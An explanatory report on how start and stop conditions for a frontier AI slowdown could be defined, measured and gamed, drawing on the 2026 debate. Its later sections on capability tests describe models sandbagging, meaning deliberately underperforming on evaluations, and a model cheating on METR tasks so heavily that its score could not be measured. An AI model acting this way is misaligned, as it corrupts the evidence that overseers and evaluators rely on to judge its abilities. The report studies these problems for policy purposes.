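# Start and stop conditions for a slowdown of frontier AI

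## What a slowdown is and what its conditions consist of

A slowdown of frontier AI is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. A company can slow itself down, a government can slow the companies on its territory, and several governments can agree to slow down together. Whoever does it has to specify the event or measurement that starts the slowdown (the start condition) and the one that eases or ends it (the stop condition).

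Some conditions sound simpler than they are. For example, governments might agree to hold back frontier AI until DNA synthesis screening is in wide use, meaning that makers of synthetic DNA check their customers and what they order. They might choose this condition because AI may help someone design a dangerous virus, and screening makes the virus harder to build. But nobody could apply the condition as it stands, because "wide use" could refer to the share of makers that screen, the share of orders they check, or the number of countries with a law on screening. These measures can differ widely, and even if nine makers in ten screen, a determined buyer can go to the tenth. Someone also has to measure adoption, and someone has to announce when it is high enough. By late November 2026 the United States had a national policy on nucleic acid screening, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter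 *AI #196*. One official might decide that this policy meets the condition, while another might first want to see makers comply with it.

### The debate of 2026

Much of the current vocabulary comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz reprinted it with 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international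 work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research.

That is a request for tools. The letter has no start or stop condition, and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks the careful wording allowed people to sign even if they doubted that the time to act had come.

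OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. This is a start condition of a sort, but it has no numerical threshold. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios reported a growing consensus that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Three weeks after the letter there was still no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, although the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than the signatories. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development at once.

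In September Amodei published his own plan. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, summarised its steps as outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the aim. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cited a White House accord that advocated steps like his first one across the industry, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also proposed five principles for federal law to legislators and disclosed that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president,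 Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A pause is a slowdown in which work to make frontier systems more capable stops altogether. Sanders asked for a pause, while Amodei rejects one as infeasible and undesirable but still wants companies to slow down. Participants in the 2026 debate have come to call what Amodei wants "pacing", which means a managed slowdown, usually one that still allows progress.

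People use "slowdown" and "pause" loosely. When Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, StanislavKrym (2026) reported it on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining did wait from November to January, but Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that smaller internal research continued, so Anthropic slowed down without pausing.

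A slowdown, as some of those discussing it use the word, may still mean faster progress than today's. Amodei promised in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "progress will still seem fast". Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. IFP, a Washington think tank that finds the term "pacing" vague, also thinks that paced automated AI research might bring much faster improvement than the present. All three compare the slowdown with the acceleration they expect once AI does most of the research. A reader who doubts that acceleration will see no slowdown in the same proposal, or only a nominal one.

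*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get developed in a given jurisdiction. An inspector can at least try to establish whether a system above some level exists. This gives the definition a practical advantage over one that compares progress with how fast it would otherwise have gone, which nobody can observe.

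Sources disagree about whether delaying a model's release counts as a slowdown. Siegler writes that the White House's vetting plan would in effect slow the frontier. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, does not count holding back finished models as pacing, because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. ChinaTalk's position seems stronger, since a company can keep improving a model it is not allowed to sell and can use it internally to build the next one. The same reasoning applies to the restrictions that US officials placed on particular models in the summer of 2026. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a third.

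### What a government could limit

A slowdown also needs a target. The AI Futures Project's August proposal gives four options, written for the US government but meant to be adaptable to an international agreement.

The simplest slowdown is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers (external inference), which would leave none for training. The group acknowledges that the pause would be imperfect, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and human engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run. It regards the pause as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

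The second option sets minimum shares of a company's computing power for particular uses. A company might have to devote 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, since much work is both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety share. A company that hid capability research there would bear the full expense and give its competitors the benefit. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with a composite of benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares. Larsen and Dean (2026) developed this option in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (the runaway growth that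 could follow when AI improves AI) by a year.

Under the third option, companies may use only older models to help build AI. AI Futures suggests, for instance, models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows companies most if AI greatly speeds up research and hardly at all if it does not, so sceptics of that speedup have little reason to object. Amodei's November proposal is similar but has a shorter delay, with companies waiting 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, with security and safety research exempt.

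The last option is to cap the risk from a company's operations, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this the best regime in principle and the hardest to run well.

The group would introduce the options roughly in this order, using either minimum shares or older models, but not both. Each change from one option to the next therefore needs its own condition. The group is confident that strict pacing should be in force by the time AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, but its members disagree about whether to begin it today.

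### The six parts of a condition

Start and stop conditions have the same anatomy. Each has six parts, and the DNA example leaves nearly all of them blank.

1. The quantity observed is whatever someone looks at to see whether the condition holds, such as the share of DNA orders that makers screen.
2. The threshold is the value that counts as enough, say 95% of orders.
3. The measurer collects the evidence. Makers could report on themselves, or an inspector could send them test orders.
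4. The decider declares that the evidence meets the threshold. This could be the measurer, but it could also be a minister, a court or a conference of states.
5. The default is what happens if the decider is deadlocked or no measurement arrives.
6. The consequence is what changes once the decider has spoken: which limits come into force or fall away, and for whom.

Recent proposals differ in which parts they supply. In Amodei's waiting period, the quantity is elapsed time and the threshold is 60 to 90 days. Unless the responsible agency extends the wait, the company may deploy its model when the period ends. This is nearly complete, although someone would still have to judge which models are enough of an advance to trigger the wait. Pachocki proposed something close to the reverse in November. Companies would measure perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text,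 and agree not to pass a set level until they can understand and track their models' behaviour to a defined standard. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) points out that he did not name a first threshold. His proposal therefore supplies a quantity and a consequence, but the threshold would still have to be negotiated.

Anthropic both sets the conditions for ending its delay and decides whether they have been met. It wants better protection for its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions. If it is not satisfied in January, it will wait longer. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, and that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Tech Trenches concedes that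 the company had reported a delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is decent evidence that the training date really moved, but it does not help outsiders judge whether the security and alignment work has reached the standard, which is what matters for a stop condition.

The default, meaning what happens if the deciders cannot agree, is easy to overlook. If they deadlock over starting a slowdown, companies continue at full speed. A deadlock over ending one prolongs it, unless the rules contain an expiry date, in which case the limits end on that date whether or not anything is safer. Whoever drafts the default therefore chooses whether a deadlock risks too little restriction or too much.

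### Relaxation, termination and withdrawal

Limits can loosen in several ways that the word "end" doesn't distinguish. A relaxation is a partial loosening, such as replacing a full pause with minimum compute shares, or raising the share that companies may spend on capability research from 5% to 10%. Final termination removes all limits for everyone they bind, because the stop condition holds. Withdrawal is when one party leaves before the slowdown has achieved its purpose, and a withdrawal clause is the rule that permits it.

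The same event can lead to more than one of these. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US might relax its cap on assessed risk if China accelerated, and could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Neither step would mean that AI had become safer. Under a treaty, a country that sped up for this reason would be withdrawing, and its partners would have to decide whether to stay. The group also warns that unused computing power piles up during a long agreement and could feed a very fast burst of progress if the agreement dissolves. This stock of unused chips and methods, known as overhang, makes a withdrawal more dangerous than a return to the position before the slowdown would be.

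### Why the purpose comes first

In the July letter, the signatories wanted time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test environment today or machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that it was right for a letter. People who disagree about the danger can sign the same request, but they could hardly apply the same stop condition because they would be waiting for different things.

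AI companies mention safety research most often as the purpose of a slowdown. Amodei has argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, lists similar unsolved problems, including the tricks users employ to get round a model's safeguards and the tendency of some training methods to encourage models to go rogue. Evidence that a slowdown had achieved this purpose would have to come from inside the AI companies.

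Evidence about society's defences comes from DNA makers, hospitals or the owners of vulnerable software. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their technology, so racing ahead might simply deliver the results to China. It thinks a slowdown spent on security could even enlarge the American lead. The group also mentions using the time to find solutions to job losses, though its own proposals concentrate on existential risk. Some people want time to negotiate. Larsen and Dean, for example, do not expect their year of delay to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

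The DNA condition is easier to assess once the purpose of the slowdown is fixed. Screening defends against one route to one kind of attack. The spread of screening is at least relevant evidence if the purpose is to make synthetic viruses harder to obtain. But if the slowdown is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, it might end years before they have learned this or continue after they have, because DNA makers adopt screening on a different timetable.

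The choice of limit also depends on the slowdown's purpose. A rule that 70% of computing power must go to customers leaves less for building stronger models, which suits a slowdown intended to help safety research. It also puts more AI into workplaces sooner. IFP counts that faster spread as a benefit, but it would defeat the purpose of a slowdown meant to give workers time to adjust.

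## How to judge a condition: accuracy, verification and resistance to gaming

A condition can suit the purpose of a slowdown and still start or end it at the wrong moment. The slowdown may start too early, too late or not at all, and once started it may end too early or never. Each error harms different people, which is one reason they disagree about how strict a condition should be.

### Who pays for each error

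Starting a slowdown too early delays whatever good AI would have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might learn to cure. The old and the sick lose most from a delay because they may not live to see it end. A premature pause can also work against people who worry about AI, because if the danger hasn't appeared by the time the pause ends, others may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

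The campaign group PauseAI accepts that an early pause could forfeit benefits, but believes that the risk is already high enough to justify one. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if you don't know when a deadline falls, you should act as if it were the earliest possible one. This is reasonable if being late is far worse than being early. But the argument leaves out the costs that Bostrom describes, and anyone who applied it to every uncertain danger would never end a slowdown.

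If a slowdown starts too late, everyone is exposed to the risk, including people in countries that have no AI company and no say in the matter. PauseAI considers a late start the most likely failure. Vague conditions make it more likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" because the developer does not specify what would trigger the pause. If a company doesn't name a trigger, nobody can show that it failed to pause when it should have.

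Ending a slowdown too early exposes the same people to the same risk, or to a greater one if a long slowdown has built up an overhang. PauseAI quotes AI researcher Nora Belrose's estimate that AI chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster by the end of a ten-year pause. PauseAI takes this seriously, although it thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, and it would also pause the relevant chip development.

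A slowdown that never ends would permanently deprive everyone of the benefits of frontier AI. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very sick, so it is in their interest to wait a few more decades for safer AI. By then, others in the same position have replaced them and also prefer to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world of many rivals, but worries more about an international body with broad discretion. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 forum post by an Anima Labs contributor who writes as antra, argues that politics would make ending a pause "virtually impossible", and that countries and companies would foresee this and cheat. One commenter replied that people would want to resume once they had real reason to trust AI. Another doesn't consider a permanent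 halt an error, because they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence whenever someone builds it, and would happily take ten more years for eight billion people.

### Four criteria for relaxing an agreement

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has made the most systematic attempt to say what a good condition looks like. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four criteria for conditions that relax an international agreement:

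- Accuracy means that the condition holds when countries have adequately dealt with the risks of advanced AI, and does not hold otherwise, even if someone tries to manipulate it.
- Verifiability means that it is unambiguous whether the condition holds, and that someone can produce evidence which all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that each country keeps a plausible way out in case its own view of the risks and benefits changes.
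- Precedent means that a similar condition has worked in an earlier agreement.

When these criteria conflict, Finke would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and precedent last. He bases this order on what the signatories would want under an agreement in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power used to train a model. He also assumes that they have no technical means of halting each other's AI development. Sovereignty ranks so high because a country that can't leave lawfully may break the agreement, and the others could do little about it.

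The ranking rests on three further assumptions. The first is that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. A larger lead would favour accuracy over verifiability and precedent, provided that the leading country mainly wants to reduce the risk. The second is that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. States with such fears accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. The third is that governments expect AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time, so they have a lot to gain from lifting the limits as soon as it is safe.

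The assumption about fear seems the weakest. Finke argues that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share that fear. But a government might sign because an incident had alarmed its voters, or to hold back a rival. By Finke's own reasoning, sovereignty and verifiability would then matter more. The order would also change for a company that slows itself down. Sovereignty is hardly an issue there, since the company can resume whenever it likes, but verifiability matters a great deal, because without it outsiders have only the company's word, as they do with Anthropic's delay of its next model.

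### Why accurate conditions are hard to verify

A date is the easiest condition to verify, but it doesn't indicate whether AI is dangerous. PauseAI would resume development when there is a broad consensus that we know how to build frontier AI safely. This is close to what we want to know, but it leaves open whose agreement counts and how broad it has to be. According to Finke, accuracy and ease of verification conflict because progress in research and in society's resilience is hard to determine unambiguously.

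The same problem arises in deciding which models to restrict. PauseAI would stop the development of large general models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or are likely to surpass GPT-4, a model from 2023. An inspector could count parameters and operations. PauseAI added the comparison with GPT-4 because smaller models can be dangerous too, but admits that this criterion is tricky to enforce because it is hard to predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

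Finke rates six types of condition on accuracy and verifiability, and none rates high on both. Only progress in preparedness, his term for safety research together with society's readiness for AI, rates high on accuracy, and its verifiability is medium. A fixed time limit rates high on verifiability but low on accuracy. The ratings are his own judgement, and they don't follow a strict trade-off, since the right to withdraw because of extraordinary events rates low on both. Preparedness looks like the best choice on these ratings, but nobody can yet specify how much is enough, so he recommends leaving that to an organisation that the agreement would set up.

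Better safety tests would help, but perhaps slowly. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass barely helps to tell them apart. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would need about 25 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was 10%, assuming it stayed the same throughout. Such tests are much better at exposing systems that are clearly dangerous. A condition that rules out obvious danger is therefore usable sooner than one that requires the risk to be below a precise figure.

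### What follows when a condition holds

An example with invented numbers shows how useful an imperfect condition can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that lifting the limits would be safe, and the condition holds in 90% of safe cases and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 are safe and 700 are unsafe. The condition holds in 270 of the safe cases and 140 of the unsafe ones, or 410 in all. So if the condition holds, the probability that lifting the limits is safe is 270/410, or about 66%.

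This is a big improvement on 30%, but when officials lift the limits, they do so too early a third of the time. The condition is more informative when it does not hold, because only 30 of the remaining 590 cases, about 5%, are safe.

Gaming could make the condition much less reliable. Suppose that companies learn to satisfy it without making AI safer, so that it now holds in 50% of the unsafe cases. It then holds in 270 safe cases and 350 unsafe ones, and the probability of safety when it holds falls to 270/620, or about 44%. The condition is still somewhat informative, since 44% is higher than the initial 30%, but officials who conclude that AI is safe whenever the condition holds will be wrong about 56% of the time.

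Whether 66% is enough depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that lifting the limits is safe, L the harm from lifting them when it is unsafe, and D the harm from keeping them when lifting them is safe. Lifting them is better if (1 − p) × L is less than p × D, which means p must exceed L/(L + D). If both errors are equally bad, officials need more than 50%. They should then lift the limits at 66% and keep them at 44%, so the gaming alone reverses the correct decision. If lifting the limits too early is nine times as bad as keeping them needlessly, officials need more than 90%, and neither figure is enough.

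People disagree widely about how to weigh these harms. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it at once raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. By that standard, even the gamed condition gives far more assurance than a launch requires. But the model leaves out future generations and only compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows AI to become safer over time, he often finds that a short delay is best. Others consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. To be 95% confident of safety in the example, they would need a condition that is met in at most about 2% of unsafe cases.

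The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks only 10% of cases are safe will raise that to 33% once the condition is met, while someone who starts at 60% will reach 87%, so two governments can agree on the condition and the evidence and still disagree about whether to lift the limits.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. This is Goodhart's law, which most people know in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes both versions.

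The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. All four could affect a rule that lifts the limits after a year with few serious AI incidents:

- In the regressional form, the measure and the goal are only loosely related, so a good score is partly luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A year with few incidents may just have been a lucky year.
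- In the extremal form, the relationship breaks down outside the usual range. Few incidents with today's models may mean little for much stronger ones.
- In the causal form, changing the measure leaves the goal untouched. If companies report fewer incidents, the count falls but AI is no safer.
- In the adversarial form, somebody manipulates the measure on purpose.

Pushing harder on a measure can harm the goal it stands for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the damage is limited. But if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of G, they dominate the top scores, and among those scores a higher M goes with a lower G. A government therefore can't rely on a very high threshold to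 make a poor measure safe.

The economics paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what a decision-maker can do about manipulation. It models a person whose data affect a decision, such as a borrower with a credit score. The observed figure is x = η + mβγ, where η is what the figure would be without manipulation, γ is the person's ability to game it, m is how easy the figure is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on it. The more the decision depends on the figure, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes.

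In the paper's example, a decision-maker who ignores gaming sets β, the weight given to the data, at 1. One who keeps adjusting to people's behaviour ends up at 0.7. The best choice is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because a small step below 0.7 barely reduces accuracy but does reduce gaming. Staying there takes commitment, because once people game less, the data improve and the decision-maker is tempted to rely on them more. This suggests that a rule that lifts every limit as soon as one measure crosses a threshold gives people the strongest possible reason to game that measure.

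The comparison is limited because, as Frankel and Kartik acknowledge, manipulation produces nothing of value in their model. But a company that improves its security only to get the limits lifted is still more secure. The better the condition, the more of the effort to meet it goes into real safety work.

The timing of an improvement can also be a sign of gaming. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game in which one side watches another's performance and decides when to end the relationship, while the other side can secretly inflate its results at some loss to itself. In this game, performance often spikes shortly before the relationship ends. Too much transparency can also reduce what the watching side learns, because it affects how much the other side manipulates. A regulator should probably be wary of a sudden improvement just before a decision,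 and should not assume that collecting more data will solve the problem.

### Gaming in both directions

Companies that want to build stronger models have an interest in gaming both kinds of condition. They will try to meet a stop condition whether or not they achieve what it was meant to ensure. They would also try to avoid meeting a start condition, for instance by letting a model underperform on tests of its capabilities.

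Other people may want the limits to stay. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra expects businesses threatened by AI to support a pause for their own benefit. Finke warns that someone could spend heavily on keeping an agreement in force after AI development has become safe. If lifting the limits requires an absence of incidents, the simplest way to keep them is to cause one. Such an incident might be hard to tell from the rest, because malicious actors already cause many of them. The AI Risk Repository attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors. If the condition requires a country to join a shared project, that country could also keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

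The two kinds of gaming do different damage. In the table, opponents of the limits raise the rate for unsafe cases from 20% to 50%, as before. Supporters halve the rates for both safe and unsafe cases, to 45% and 10% respectively.

| In 1,000 cases | Condition holds | Of these, safe | Condition does not hold | Of these, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 410 | 66% | 590 | 5% |
| Gaming by opponents of the limits | 620 | 44% | 380 | 8% |
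| Gaming by supporters of the limits | 205 | 66% | 795 | 21% |

When opponents of the limits game the condition, they mainly make meeting it weaker evidence of safety. Gaming by supporters mainly makes an unmet condition weaker evidence of danger, and it keeps the limits in place in 165 of the 300 safe cases instead of 30. A measurer who watches only for companies cheating to escape the limits will miss gaming by supporters.

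### Whether the condition responds in time

A condition can satisfy all four of Finke's criteria and still be too slow. Suppose the measurer needs three months to collect the evidence, the decider needs two, and the limits take one more month to come into force. Companies then continue at full speed for six months after AI reaches the threshold, which is nearly as long as the American lead that Finke assumes. To compensate, the drafters must lower the threshold by as much as AI improves in six months. This causes more false alarms, so a slow condition is also less accurate. Countries had more time to protect the ozone layer, and agreed on research first and on binding limits two years later. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential.

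One way to save time is to write the rules in advance. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, the advocate of a pause wants detailed legislation ready for the next serious incident. Antra doubts that the legislation would survive, because politicians would rewrite it at the decisive moment to suit themselves. Even if it survived, it would only speed up the decision and not the measurement.

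Stop conditions can lag too. If a council of experts meets once a year, the limits could last almost a year longer than necessary, and the sick and the old would suffer much of the harm.

### Whether anyone can meet it

Some stop conditions may be impossible to meet. PauseAI wants development to resume when provably safe AI becomes possible, and offers clear conditions like this to answer the fear of an endless pause. But Finke notes that many people in AI development regard provable safety as unattainable. If they are right, even this clearly stated condition amounts to a permanent ban. Political obstacles can have the same effect. Finke considers ending an agreement once countries have created a joint global AI project, but worries that this is too unlikely because it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could create a body that rivals the states themselves.

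A slowdown can also prevent people from meeting its stop condition. If the limits end only when researchers show they can control much stronger models, but nobody may build such models, researchers cannot produce the evidence. PauseAI would therefore let developers train certain larger models with approval, if they can assure the models' safety. Other supporters of a pause would have researchers develop safety methods on weaker models and test them on stronger ones, up to the strongest the agreement allows. This works only if methods that succeed on one model also succeed on the next, and commenters on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* disagree about whether they do.

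## Starting when AI reaches a measured capability

A slowdown can begin when AI models reach a certain size, pass a certain test or take over a certain amount of work. These triggers differ in how closely they track danger. The computing power that goes into a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to what the model can do. AI's effect on the speed of AI research is much closer to what many supporters of a slowdown fear, but people who try to measure it get very different results.

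### Training compute

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that the main trigger for a global pause be training compute, which is also one of PauseAI's criteria for restricting models. They mention limits of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed could complete such a run in about 28 hours. They favour compute because it is objective and lets regulators step in before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They would not use tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, since these only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

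As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of danger. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations is about as capable as one that would have taken 8 × 10^25 at the start. If AI makes this progress three times as fast, the same gain takes one year. A fixed compute limit therefore goes out of date fastest when AI is accelerating its own development, which is when many people would most want a slowdown.

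Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit. The panel could lower it whenever a model matches earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This seems workable, but it makes even a compute trigger depend on capability tests.

A limit on training runs also misses the research done between them. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final training run uses only about 10% of a company's research compute, although this figure comes from one company in one year. Most improvements in algorithms come from the remaining 90%.

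### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a well-defended computer network. These tests give the most direct evidence available about dangers that people already know of. Companies mostly test their own models, and few commit to letting outsiders repeat the tests. Many companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

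*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company has a clear policy of halting development when its safeguards aren't good enough. No company scored above 50% on it, and eight scored 25% or less. The study also found that most companies avoid numbers in their capability thresholds. For example, they write of "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without saying how much help is meaningful.

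Even the four companies with the best scores for halting have left themselves ways to avoid it. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the capability level it calls Critical, but its leadership makes all final decisions and may accept the remaining risk. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not meet it if a competitor's is equally dangerous. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally and published a long explanation.

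The study assessed what companies wrote, so a company that is careful in private can still score badly. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has written. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This clearly met the trigger, but it required a halt only if the safeguards were insufficient, which OpenAI judges itself.

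A threshold also can't start a slowdown until a test shows that a model has reached it. Naver, a South Korean company, says it tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies say little or nothing about how often they test.

A model can also score too low on a test because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might have trained it to do so, or the model might hide its abilities without being asked. The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could probably catch a company doing this. They could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both methods require extensive access to the company. The search would be less useful against a model that underperforms on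 its own, because there would be no such training to find.

### A general capability index

A government could start a slowdown when a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reaches a set level or begins to rise faster. The AI Futures Project suggests including some private tests, so that companies can't prepare for them, and perhaps giving more weight to risky abilities such as AI research. Without this weighting, an index is only a rough guide to danger, because a model can become much better at hacking while its average score hardly changes.

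IFP reports that Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, higher trend. One likely reason is that companies have unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, an index of released models will lag by at least as long as companies hold back their best models, which they can use for research in the meantime. A government that wants to use an index as a trigger would therefore need results from inside the companies.

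### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It records how long people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

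Most people can understand what it means for AI to do a week's work, which makes the measure look well suited to a trigger. But in June 2026 METR (2026) could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on so many tasks. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

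Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. If the length doubles every four months, a change in how METR scores cheating could move the start of a slowdown by about a year and a half.

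Even without cheating, the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who sets a threshold by extending the early trend may expect AI to reach it earlier than it will.

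It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real work. In November METR tried to bring its evaluations closer to real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's evaluations of public models, which now include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

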